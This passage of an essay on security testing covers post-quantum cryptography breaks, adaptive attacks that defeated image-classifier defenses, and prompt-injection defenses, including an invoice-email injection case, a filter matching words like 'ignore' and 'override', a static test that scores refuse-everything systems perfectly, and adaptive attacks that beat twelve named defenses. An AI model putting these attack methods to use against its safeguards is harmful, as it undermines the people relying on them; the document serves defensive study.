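| August 2024 | Standards published | 3 of the 4 chosen |
| March 2025 | Backup chosen | 1 of the fourth-round candidates |

Researchers broke several first-round designs within weeks, and five teams withdrew. The rest of the process was slower. Researchers posted attacks to a public mailing list and discussed them at conferences, including six held by NIST between 2018 and 2025 (NIST, *Workshops and Timeline*, 2017). Many of the attackers had their own designs in the contest, so they had good reason to examine the others closely. They had complete information and years to adapt their attacks, which made this a far harder test than the 100 recorded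 messages that the engineer tried on the email filter.

In July 2022, NIST chose Kyber for key exchange and Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+ for signatures. The first three rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. SPHINCS+ relies only on hash functions. It is slower and has much larger signatures, but NIST wanted a signature scheme that would remain secure if someone broke the lattice-based ones.

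NIST published three of the four as standards in August 2024, eight years after the process began, according to NCCoE's *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Kyber became ML-KEM, Dilithium became ML-DSA, and SPHINCS+ became SLH-DSA. The standard for Falcon, FN-DSA, has taken longer. In 2025, NIST chose HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. HQC was still unfinished in December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026), so NIST had no finished standard that could replace ML-KEM.

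### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow was one of the three signature finalists. A Rainbow signature is a solution to a large system of quadratic equations. Only the signer can find a solution easily, because only the signer knows how the equations were built. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt published the design in 2005. In February 2022, Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, released *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His attack found the secret key from the public key alone in 53 hours on average.

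He ran it against the lowest security level of the second-round version. The third-round version had somewhat larger parameters, so his attack needed more computation there, but it was still better than any earlier one. Rainbow's designers could have recovered some of the lost security with bigger keys, but its public keys were already about 160 kilobytes, and NIST dropped it.

SIKE was broken even faster. It was a key-exchange method whose secret was a path between elliptic curves, and it was attractive because its public keys were small, at 330 bytes for the lowest security level compared with 800 for Kyber. The underlying design dated from 2011. NIST moved SIKE into the fourth round on July 5, 2022. Before the end of the month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven had an attack that recovered a secret key at the lowest level in about 62 minutes on one core of an ordinary processor.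 They also solved a smaller challenge, for which Microsoft had offered $50,000, in about six minutes.

For the exchange to work, each side in SIKE had to publish the positions of a few extra points along with its curve. Castryck and Decru used those points to guess the secret path one stretch at a time, checking each guess with a theorem that Ernst Kani proved in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the design. Larger keys would have helped little because the attack's running time grew slowly with key size.

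### How much years of survival are worth

If all we know about a design is that it has survived for *n* years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude estimate of its chance of surviving another *m*: (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). For SIKE in 2022, the chance of lasting another 20 years comes to 12/32, or about 38 percent, and for Rainbow it is about 47 percent. Cryptographers knew much more about both designs, so nobody should take these numbers literally. But 20 years is a normal working life for a standard, and a decade without a break is weaker evidence that a design will last that long than it may seem.

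How much a scheme's years of public exposure count as evidence also depends on who was attacking it. Few people understood the mathematics behind SIKE, and most of those who knew Kani's theorem were not trying to break cryptography. Many more people have tried to break lattice-based schemes.

Checking whether attacks are improving is an unreliable test. It would have helped with Rainbow, since Beullens had already published a better attack in 2020, but it would have been misleading with SIKE. In 2017, Christophe Petit had shown that the extra points made some variants of the design weak, but the best attack on SIKE itself had barely improved. Researchers had even concluded that this attack needed more resources than they had thought, and the SIKE team offered smaller keys in response.

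Still, the process worked, because both designs failed before NIST had standardized them and almost nobody had to replace anything. By contrast, half the web was using RC4 when similar weaknesses in it were already public. NIST had also put SIKE in a separate category for designs that were promising but needed more study, a label that OWASP's cheat sheets lack. But the process was slow, and anyone who waited for the final standards sent eight more years of traffic that an attacker could record.

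The loss of Rainbow left NIST short of signature schemes that don't use lattices, and in 2022 it asked for more. One of the entries, a lattice scheme called HAWK, failed in July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers found the attack with an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. The work took the model about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attack cut the estimated number of operations needed to break the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the two larger versions, the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which are still far too many operations to be practical.

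HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement. The newsletter qtonicquantum points out that they had known since June, which gave them weeks to check the mathematics, and that HAWK had been open to public attack since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. If a model can find in days what reviewers missed in four years, a scheme's survival up to 2025 is weaker evidence of its security than it used to be, and it matters more whether the scheme survives a serious attack with current models.

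### Using the old and new algorithms together

A hybrid key exchange lets people adopt a young algorithm without trusting it completely. The two computers agree on one secret with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, then feed both into a function that produces the encryption key. An attacker who learns only one secret can't compute the key. If the two algorithms have independent chances *p* and *q* of being broken, the chance that both are broken is *pq*, or 1 percent when each chance is 10 percent.

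In 2019, Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections, always combined with an elliptic-curve exchange called X25519. When SIKE was broken three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break X25519 to read them. But a hybrid like this protects against a failure of the new algorithm only while the old one remains secure, so those recordings will be readable once a quantum computer can break X25519.

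Hybrid key exchange adds little traffic compared with using ML-KEM alone. At the usual security level, ML-KEM sends 1,184 bytes in one direction and 1,088 in the other, and X25519 adds 32 each way, less than 3 percent. When Chrome turned on a hybrid by default for desktop users in April 2024, some servers and firewalls dropped the connection because the browser's opening message no longer fit in one packet. The size of the new algorithm caused this, and it would have happened without the old one. The main drawback of a hybrid is complexity, because developers have to maintain two algorithms and a method of combining them, and will eventually need another migration to remove the old one.

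Hybrid signatures are more awkward. A document or certificate carries two signatures, and the software that checks it must require both to be valid. If it accepts either one alone, an attacker only has to forge the weaker one.

Government agencies disagree about whether to require hybrids. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, set out three phases in 2022. At first, products could add post-quantum algorithms only as defense in depth on top of established ones. From about 2025 they could claim post-quantum security, but only in a hybrid, and from about 2030 they could use the new algorithms alone. ANSSI exempted hash-based signatures, which it already trusted. Germany's BSI has also recommended that developers combine the new lattice schemes with an older algorithm.

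The US National Security Agency (NSA) says it trusts the new algorithms and won't require hybrids for national security systems, because they add complexity and a second transition. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has treated hybrids as a temporary measure at most. NIST allows but does not require them, and its final transition report confirms that hybrid key exchange can pass the validation needed for federal use, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*.

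For key exchange, I think France and Germany have the better argument. The NSA's confidence may well be justified, but plenty of experts were confident in SIKE, and 32 bytes is a small addition for insurance. ANSSI's plan is also an example of how to recommend a technique early and announce in advance when the recommendation will get stronger. The case is weaker for signatures, which are harder to combine correctly and less urgent.

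### The lattice results of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a collection of results on lattice cryptography, including a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. These schemes use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern lets a short key describe a large grid. At the lowest security level, an ML-KEM public key is 800 bytes, compared with 9,616 for FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without the structure. NIST dropped FrodoKEM in 2022, mainly because it was much less efficient, but Germany's BSI kept recommending it.

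Critics had long worried that an attacker might exploit the pattern. In June 2026, Daniel Bernstein, one of the researchers who broke RC4 in TLS, argued on his cr.yp.to blog that no expert would now rely on ideal lattices, which have a particularly rigid structure. A well-known 2012 security proof for a related problem, Ring-LWE, assumes that some problems on ideal lattices are hard.

Anthropic's attack exploits structure. For a fixed number of components, it takes about *n*^O(log *n*) steps, where *n* measures the size of each component. This quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than exponential growth. For example, doubling *n* from 512 to 1,024 raises *n*^(log₂ *n*) from 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁰, but raises 2ⁿ from 2⁵¹² to 2¹⁰²⁴.

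Such a formula leaves out constants, so it gives little indication of how many operations an attack would need at any particular size. At *n* = 256, the value in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, *n*^(log₂ *n*) is only 2⁶⁴, but a constant of 20 in the exponent would turn that into 2¹²⁸⁰. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations and are already infeasible. CIRG is a new panel of 21 experts, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

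The formula also doesn't match how the standards scale. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding components and keeping *n* fixed at 256, but the attack's advantage appears as *n* increases.

The result was more serious as theory. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, wrote that Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he accepted that the attack was impractical. He and CIRG don't really contradict each other, because theorists define hardness by how the computation an attack needs grows with the size of the problem, while engineers need to know how much it needs at one size. But people chose these standards partly because they trusted the theory. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that Anthropic itself said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

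CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and can't say whether they will reach real key sizes. It still recommends continuing the transition to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's RSA and elliptic curves with far less effort. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support and encourages hybrids of schemes with different mathematical foundations. It also wants NIST to standardize more varied designs, even if they are less efficient. Some of Anthropic's other findings strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, so FrodoKEM looks better now than it did in 2022.

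### Three days to an official answer

In a December 1 post for the security company Trail of Bits, Ryan told people who already used the new standards to do nothing for now. He thought a rushed change was more likely to expose their data than the attack was, and he expected the standards bodies to need weeks or months. NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

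That was quick for this field, and very quick compared with the 25 years before anyone tested scheduled password changes. This was partly because Anthropic had shared its results with several members of CIRG on November 16, two weeks before publication, so work could start early. NIST also had specific claims to check, since its standards state how hard each key size should be to break. But NIST published only its conclusion, while CIRG estimated the resources the attack requires and gave the formula behind it, so other cryptographers can challenge its analysis.

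NIST is also changing its schedule. Its *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, by Moody, Perlner and colleagues (2026), published on October 27, deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 and disallows them after 2035, the same status terms NIST used for SHA-1. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports earlier federal milestones of 2030 for key exchange and 2031 for signatures. According to Soghoian's *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), NIST told organizations five weeks later to speed up and promised a more aggressive timetable.

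The hurry had more to do with the old cryptography than with lattices. On December 2, the NSA and other US agencies said AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies said that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected and that they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

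Nobody has officially named the affected algorithms. According to Soghoian, Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected, and Filippo Valsorda, whose CSRF research OWASP's contributors had relied on, inferred an attack on common 256-bit curves that needs no quantum computer. If he is right, the elliptic-curve half of today's hybrids protects less than their designers intended. The hybrids would still be no weaker than ML-KEM alone, but CIRG's advice to combine different foundations might then mean pairing ML-KEM with a code-based scheme like HQC.

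### When attackers can't publish

Anthropic and OpenAI defended their testing by arguing that cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". But they are withholding their methods, and the government may want more secrecy. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report. The NSA is also considering security clearances for sensitive work and seeing any significant findings before others do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements.

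The case for delaying publication is good when an attack threatens systems that people can't replace quickly. HAWK's designers had several weeks' notice, and no production system depended on the scheme. A permanent restriction would be much more damaging, because NIST's process depends on attackers publishing what they find. The attacks on Rainbow and SIKE were public, so everyone could see why the schemes failed. If the best attackers need permission to publish, the absence of a known attack on HQC in 2030 could mean that HQC is strong or that someone has classified the result. Researchers in other countries would also carry on, as Soghoian told Reuters.

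CIRG has asked the AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Failed attacks rarely get published, so cryptographers have usually had to guess what has been tried from how long a design has survived. A record of serious attempts by current models would have been more useful to NIST in July 2022 than knowing that SIKE had survived for 11 years.

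## Defenses for image classifiers: how adaptive attacks became the test

NIST's contest worked because rival cryptographers spent years trying to break each design before anyone relied on it. Early research on protecting AI models lacked this kind of testing. In the mid-2010s, researchers usually tested a new defense against existing attacks, reported excellent results, and left others to find out whether a better attack would work. In three reviews between 2017 and 2020, other researchers tested 32 defenses for image classifiers and broke or weakened 30 of them. Leading conferences had accepted at least 22 of the 32.

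### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a model that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "car". In 2013, two groups of researchers independently found an effective way to make neural networks misclassify a picture by altering it slightly. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and it may look identical to the original to a person.

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace it entirely, so any claim about a defense has to specify how much change it covers. Researchers usually measure a change by counting the pixels altered, taking the largest change to any one pixel, or calculating the Euclidean length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The changes can be too small to see. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made a network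 misclassify photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Attackers usually search systematically. With a copy of the network, they can calculate its gradient, which shows how the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. They adjust the picture accordingly and repeat the process.

Most of the experiments used one of three image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 very small color images in ten categories, and ImageNet has full-size photographs in 1,000 categories.

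### The rise and fall of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is now only of historical interest, but for a few months it looked like one of the best defenses available. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained one network in the normal way, then trained a second on the probabilities the first one produced. For a badly written 7, the first network might give 60 percent for 7 and 40 percent for 1, and the second would learn from those numbers instead of the label "7". The researchers expected this to make the second network smoother, so that its output would change less when someone altered a few pixels.

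The researchers took 100 pictures from each of two collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and tried to alter each picture so that the network would put it in each of the nine wrong categories, making 900 attempts per network. Distillation cut the attack success rate on MNIST from 95.89 to 0.45 percent, or about four successes in 900, and on CIFAR-10 from 87.89 to 5.11 percent. Accuracy on unaltered pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

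Their threat model gave the attacker access to the trained network, but they ran an attack designed for undefended networks and did not adapt it to the new defense. The test was therefore static, even though the attacker in their threat model could have done much more.

In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped another existing attack. That same month, Carlini and Wagner reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified version of the original attack succeeded on 96.4 percent of MNIST pictures against a distilled network, altering 4.7 percent of the pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86 percent of pictures against an ordinary network, so distillation had provided no protection.

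They also found why the first test was misleading. Distillation had made the network's internal scores about 80 times larger, which disrupted a calculation in the original attack, so it could no longer find the adversarial examples that still existed. A month later, the two researchers had three new attacks that succeeded on every picture they tried. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the inventors of the defense acknowledged that it "can now be evaded" and proposed a variant of it.

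The attack that broke the defense came only eight months after the original paper. A cheat sheet author who read the paper in the spring of 2016 would have seen a defense that needed one extra round of training, reduced accuracy very little and stopped more than 99 percent of attacks on one collection. It would easily have passed OWASP's feasibility rule. Testing it against a second existing attack did not reveal the problem. It would have helped to ask why the attack failed and whether anyone had tried to fix the attack.

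### Three reviews of published defenses

Some researchers tried to detect and reject altered pictures because it was so hard to make networks classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from the first seven papers on the subject. Six did significantly worse than their authors believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. When the attacker knew exactly how the detector worked, five methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple pictures.

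One detector flagged 98.5 percent of altered MNIST pictures when the attacker ignored it, but attacks designed to evade it always succeeded and had to alter the pictures only about 10 percent more. On CIFAR-10, a detector of this type could catch 70 percent of altered pictures only by also rejecting 40 percent of unaltered ones. Carlini and Wagner therefore asked researchers to report how many attacks a detector catches when its false positive rate is 1 percent.

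The best of the ten methods ran the network repeatedly with random parts switched off, and flagged a picture if the answers varied too much. It caught 60 percent of the pictures altered by Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They worked out what had gone wrong, changed the attack and succeeded 98 percent of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they could have honestly reported that the defense held up fairly well against an adaptive attack.

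*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them hid or scrambled the gradient, sometimes unintentionally. This defeated attacks that followed the gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed, as they had with distillation. The researchers estimated the missing information in other ways and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. For example, the paper introducing one defense had reported 32.8 percent accuracy under the strongest attack tested and described a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and accuracy fell to zero.

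Another of the seven changed how the network represented colors. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training, an older defense, and reported 80 percent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30 percent, while adversarial training alone held at about 47 percent. Adding the new technique as an extra layer would have made a system less robust, because the combined version was trained against an attack that was too weak. So listing an unproven technique under defense in depth can do harm.

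They also suggested some checks that take little effort. One is to raise the limit on how much the attacker may change the picture until there is effectively no limit. The attack should then succeed every time. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty and its failures are little evidence about the defense. A guidance author could look for this check in a paper without having to build an attack.

By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined how good these tests were. They chose thirteen recent defenses from ICLR and two other leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques. Many of the researchers who proposed these defenses had reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defense, without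 changing it to target their own. Others had built attacks that were needlessly complicated and worked badly.

| Review | Defenses tested | Broken or weakened | Use of adaptive tests in the field at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 2017 | 10 | 10 | Almost none |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 | 7 | About a third |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 | 13 | Nearly all |

Tramèr and colleagues counted a defense as broken if they could push its accuracy well below the published figure, though most of the thirteen ended up no better than an undefended network. They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of how often defenses fail in general. They did not, however, drop any defense because of its result. They contacted the inventors of all thirteen, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

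Given these reviews, acceptance at a good conference is weak evidence that a defense is ready to recommend. Even a report that a defense was tested against adaptive attacks is weak evidence if the testers also invented the defense and wanted it to work. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test, because each defense needs an attack designed for it. Good testing therefore takes a lot of work and depends on a few specialists. Nicholas Carlini, for instance, co-wrote all three reviews. A 2025 review of twelve language-model defenses had a similar outcome.

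### Adversarial training

The two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken were both forms of adversarial training, in which developers attack the network while training it and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the goal as choosing the network's parameters θ to minimize

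E[ max L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, δ is a change within the permitted limit, and *L* measures how wrong the network's answer is. The maximum is over all permitted changes, and E is the average over all pictures. The developer trains the network to do as well as possible on the worst version of each picture. Nobody can calculate that worst version exactly, so the developer approximates it with a strong attack.

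Mądry and colleagues reported that, under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks correctly classified more than 89 percent of MNIST pictures but only 46 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures. They published their code and invited others to attack the networks. When Athalye and colleagues tested the defense independently, they measured 47 percent on CIFAR-10, so the original claim held up. Other defenses with far better published figures had failed. Researchers have since improved on Mądry and colleagues' results.

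Adversarial training also takes roughly eight times as long as normal training if each attack takes seven steps and each step needs about as much computation as a normal training step. Mądry and colleagues found that the network has to be considerably larger too. Adversarial training usually makes the network less accurate on ordinary pictures, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's report on attacks against AI systems (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). A network trained to resist small changes to every pixel may have little protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot.

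### Randomized smoothing and its guarantee

Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical proof that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. To classify a picture, the system makes many copies, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the changes the system guards against, so those changes have little effect on the vote.

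Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer stays the same for any change whose Euclidean length is less than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

*R* is called the certified radius. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, on a scale where each color value runs from 0 to 1. *p*_A is the probability that the ordinary classifier gives the most common answer for a noisy copy, and *p*_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, it converts 0.5 to 0 and 0.9 to about 1.28.

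Suppose σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 90 percent of noisy copies "cat" and the other 10 percent "dog". Then *R* is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64. An attacker could change a single color value by up to 163 of its 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 5 levels each, and the label would still be "cat".

But a color picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 color values. Changing each value by a single level produces a change of length √150,528/255, or about 1.52, which is more than twice the certified radius. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a change that nobody would notice, much like the one that fooled an undefended network in 2016. An attack outside the radius may fail, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Cohen and colleagues also proved that these probabilities alone can't guarantee a larger radius.

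More noise gives a larger radius but makes the pictures harder to recognize. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier for a radius of 0.5 classified 67 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, and its answer was both correct and certified for 49 percent. For a radius of 3, those figures were 44 and 12 percent. An undefended ImageNet network that Athalye and colleagues used was 78 percent accurate. Smoothing is also slow, because the system has to run the classifier many times for each picture. The system can only estimate the two probabilities from a sample, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, which the developer can reduce by taking more samples.

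The certificate guarantees only that the answer won't change within the radius, so the answer may still be wrong. It doesn't cover tampering with the training data, or rotating or cropping the picture enough to exceed the radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a "Shadow Attack" that broke certified defenses. The attack makes changes that are larger than the radius but still hard to see, so it doesn't disprove the theorem.

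Real attackers may not use small changes at all. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial phishing-page detector that gave uncertain results for 4,600 samples, 100 of which researchers identified as adversarial. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring, and none had calculated a gradient. In another case, a face recognition service recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of someone else. A guarantee about tiny changes to pixels would have been of little use against most of these attacks.

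### What NIST and MITRE tell developers

The current edition of NIST's AI 100-2, published in March 2025, covers this history well. Vassilev and colleagues summarize all three reviews and warn that researchers have often published defenses after weak tests, only for stronger attacks to break them. They mention defensive distillation only as a defense that an attack has beaten. From the many proposed defenses, they pick out three classes that have "proven to be resilient": adversarial training, randomized smoothing and formal verification, which checks mathematically that no permitted change to an input can alter a network's answer. They also give the drawbacks of each. Formal verification, for example, takes too much computation for large networks and supports only some of the operations that networks use.

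It is less clear whether this amounts to a recommendation. The opening pages state that the content "reflects recommended practices" and that following it is voluntary. But most of the report describes attacks and defenses without telling readers which defenses to use. It doesn't recommend how much risk to accept, and it deliberately leaves aside how organizations should decide whether to use an AI system given the attacks and the limits of the defenses. It describes the three classes as having "the potential to provide mitigation", which is much weaker than calling them primary defenses.

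That caution fits the evidence but leaves developers with a lot to work out. Someone building a phishing detector would learn that adversarial training has survived strong attacks and reduces accuracy, but not whether to use it when attackers mostly crop and blur images. Following OWASP's instruction to be opinionated would produce a more usable page, though probably a less accurate one. A short entry could be both usable and accurate if it recommended adversarial training as an extra layer against small pixel changes, and stated that it is not enough by itself and has not been shown to stop other kinds of alteration.

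NIST's advice on testing is more direct. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers who propose a defense should also try to break it, and should measure its effects on accuracy and other qualities at the same time. They acknowledge that many such tests are poor because they are difficult and slow to do. They add that results are hard to compare across papers because researchers often use different assumptions and methods.

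MITRE's ATLAS entry on hardening models lists defensive distillation next to adversarial training, so developers can't tell from it that only adversarial training held up against adaptive attacks. The entry should label distillation "formerly recommended", or at least link to the 2016 attack that broke it.

NIST intends to update its report as attacks and defenses develop, but in early December 2026 its website still listed the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues and no later one.

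## Filters and prompt wording against prompt injection

Research on protecting language models has gone much the same way as research on protecting image classifiers, except that this time companies had already put the models into products. Researchers who proposed defenses against prompt injection mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks and reported that almost none of the attacks succeeded. In 2025, another group tested twelve defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting its attacks to each one. It got past all twelve, and most failed more than 90 percent of the time. The twelve defenses included prompts worded to keep a model on its task and filters that screen text for attacks. OWASP's cheat sheet on prompt injection lists both as primary defenses.

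### Why injected instructions are hard to filter out

Databases once had a similar problem. If a web application pasted a customer's name into a database command, an attacker could enter commands in place of a name. Developers solved this with parameterized queries, which send the command and the name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command.

Language models have no equivalent, because the developer's rules, the user's request and the text of an incoming email all reach the model as one stretch of text. Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs that every mitigation therefore "lowers probability without reaching zero".

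The words alone often don't show whether a sentence is an attack. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić et al., 2026) gives the example of a document with an instruction to send the completed report to a certain address. The assistant should send the report if the user asked it to carry out the document's instructions, but not if the user asked for a summary. A filter that checks only the document can't distinguish these cases.

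### What OWASP's cheat sheet recommends

As of July 2026, OWASP's *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* has five entries under "Primary Defenses". Four recommend filtering what users type, writing prompts that label instructions and data separately, checking the model's output for signs of an attack, and having a person approve risky requests. The fifth is mostly a warning about attackers who keep submitting variations of a request until one works. It cites research in which this succeeded 89 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 78 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given enough attempts. OWASP adds that such attackers can eventually get past most current safety measures, including content filters and rate limits, and that a robust defense may require "fundamental architectural innovations".

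The later "Additional Defenses" section includes least privilege (giving the model only the permissions it needs), checking an agent's tool calls against the user's permissions, and cleaning up text from outside sources.

Readers could easily take this order as a ranking. OWASP may have meant "primary" only as "start here", since its sample code runs several of these defenses one after another. But the CSRF cheat sheet on the same site uses its labels to separate sufficient defenses from extra layers, so a developer who has read it would reasonably expect a filter listed as primary to stop the attack.

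The entry on structured prompts also cites evidence for a different technique, StruQ, which trains a model on simulated attacks so that it learns to keep instructions and data apart. OWASP's sample code only puts a heading above the user's text and tells the model, in capital letters, that what follows is data. Even if StruQ had worked perfectly, that would have been little evidence for adding a heading to a prompt for a model without that training.

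### A filter that refuses "please delete my account"

The sample filter searches for four phrases typical of well-known attacks. It also looks for misspelled versions of six words ("ignore", "bypass", "override", "reveal", "delete" and "system"), because language models can often read scrambled words that a simple search would miss.

The misspelling check compares each word the user types with each of the six. It reports a match if both have the same length, the same first and last letters, and the same letters in between in any order. The correct spelling also meets these conditions, so the filter rejects any message containing "delete" or "system". Someone who types "please delete my account" or asks which operating system they need gets the reply "I cannot process that request."

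A developer who copied this code would block users who spell "delete" correctly and still let through some attacks that misspell it. One of the cheat sheet's own example attacks uses "delte", which the filter misses because it has five letters instead of six.

A developer could exclude exact matches by adding one condition, but other parts of the sample have similar problems. The output check replaces any answer longer than 5,000 characters with a refusal. It also rejects answers in which "instructions:" comes just before a numbered list, so a cooking assistant could have trouble giving a recipe. The code for human approval counts suspicious words in the user's request and ignores what the model is about to do. If a user asks the assistant to email the whole customer list to a stranger, the request contains no suspicious words, so nobody reviews it.

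More seriously for the email assistant, the sample pipeline screens only what the user types. In the invoice attack, the user types nothing suspicious, and the hidden instruction arrives in someone else's message. OWASP's checklist also tells developers to validate external content, but a developer who ran incoming mail through the sample filter would lose every message with the common footer asking unintended recipients to delete it.

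OWASP probably doesn't expect anyone to use the sample code in a cheat sheet unchanged, because it is an illustration. But people do copy it, as they copied the RC4 setting from Ristic's post.

### A test that rewards the mistake

OWASP also supplies a test that sends 14 fixed attack strings to the system, counts the replies containing "cannot process", and divides that count by 14. A comment in the code labels the result a "security score".

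By itself, the sample filter blocks 8 of the 14 strings, a score of 57 percent. It blocks two of those only because its misspelling check also flags correctly spelled words such as "ignore". If a developer fixed that check so that people could ask to delete their accounts, the filter would block 6 strings (43 percent).

The test includes no ordinary requests, so a system that refuses everything scores 100 percent. The test also fails a model that ignores an injected instruction and carries on with its work, because its output doesn't include "cannot process". Adding 100 ordinary requests and reporting the share refused would fix the first problem. Fixing the second would require checking whether the attacker got what they wanted.

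A corrected version would still be a static test, which developers could pass by adding its 14 strings to their filter. OWASP links to Microsoft's red-teaming advice for those who want to go further, but OWASP's own checklist for systems in use recommends regular testing "with known attack patterns".

### Twelve defenses against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable such results are. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper appeared at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. Two of its main contributors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had worked on the earlier reviews of defenses for image classifiers. Another, Chawin Sitawarin, had helped invent StruQ.

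The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first follows the model's gradient, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model, rewarding it for each success. The third uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite the most promising attempts. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 human participants. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work.

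Ten of the twelve defenses were meant to stop prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks and did no better.

| Defense | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to separate instructions from data | 100% |
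| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injection when it acts as an agent | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |

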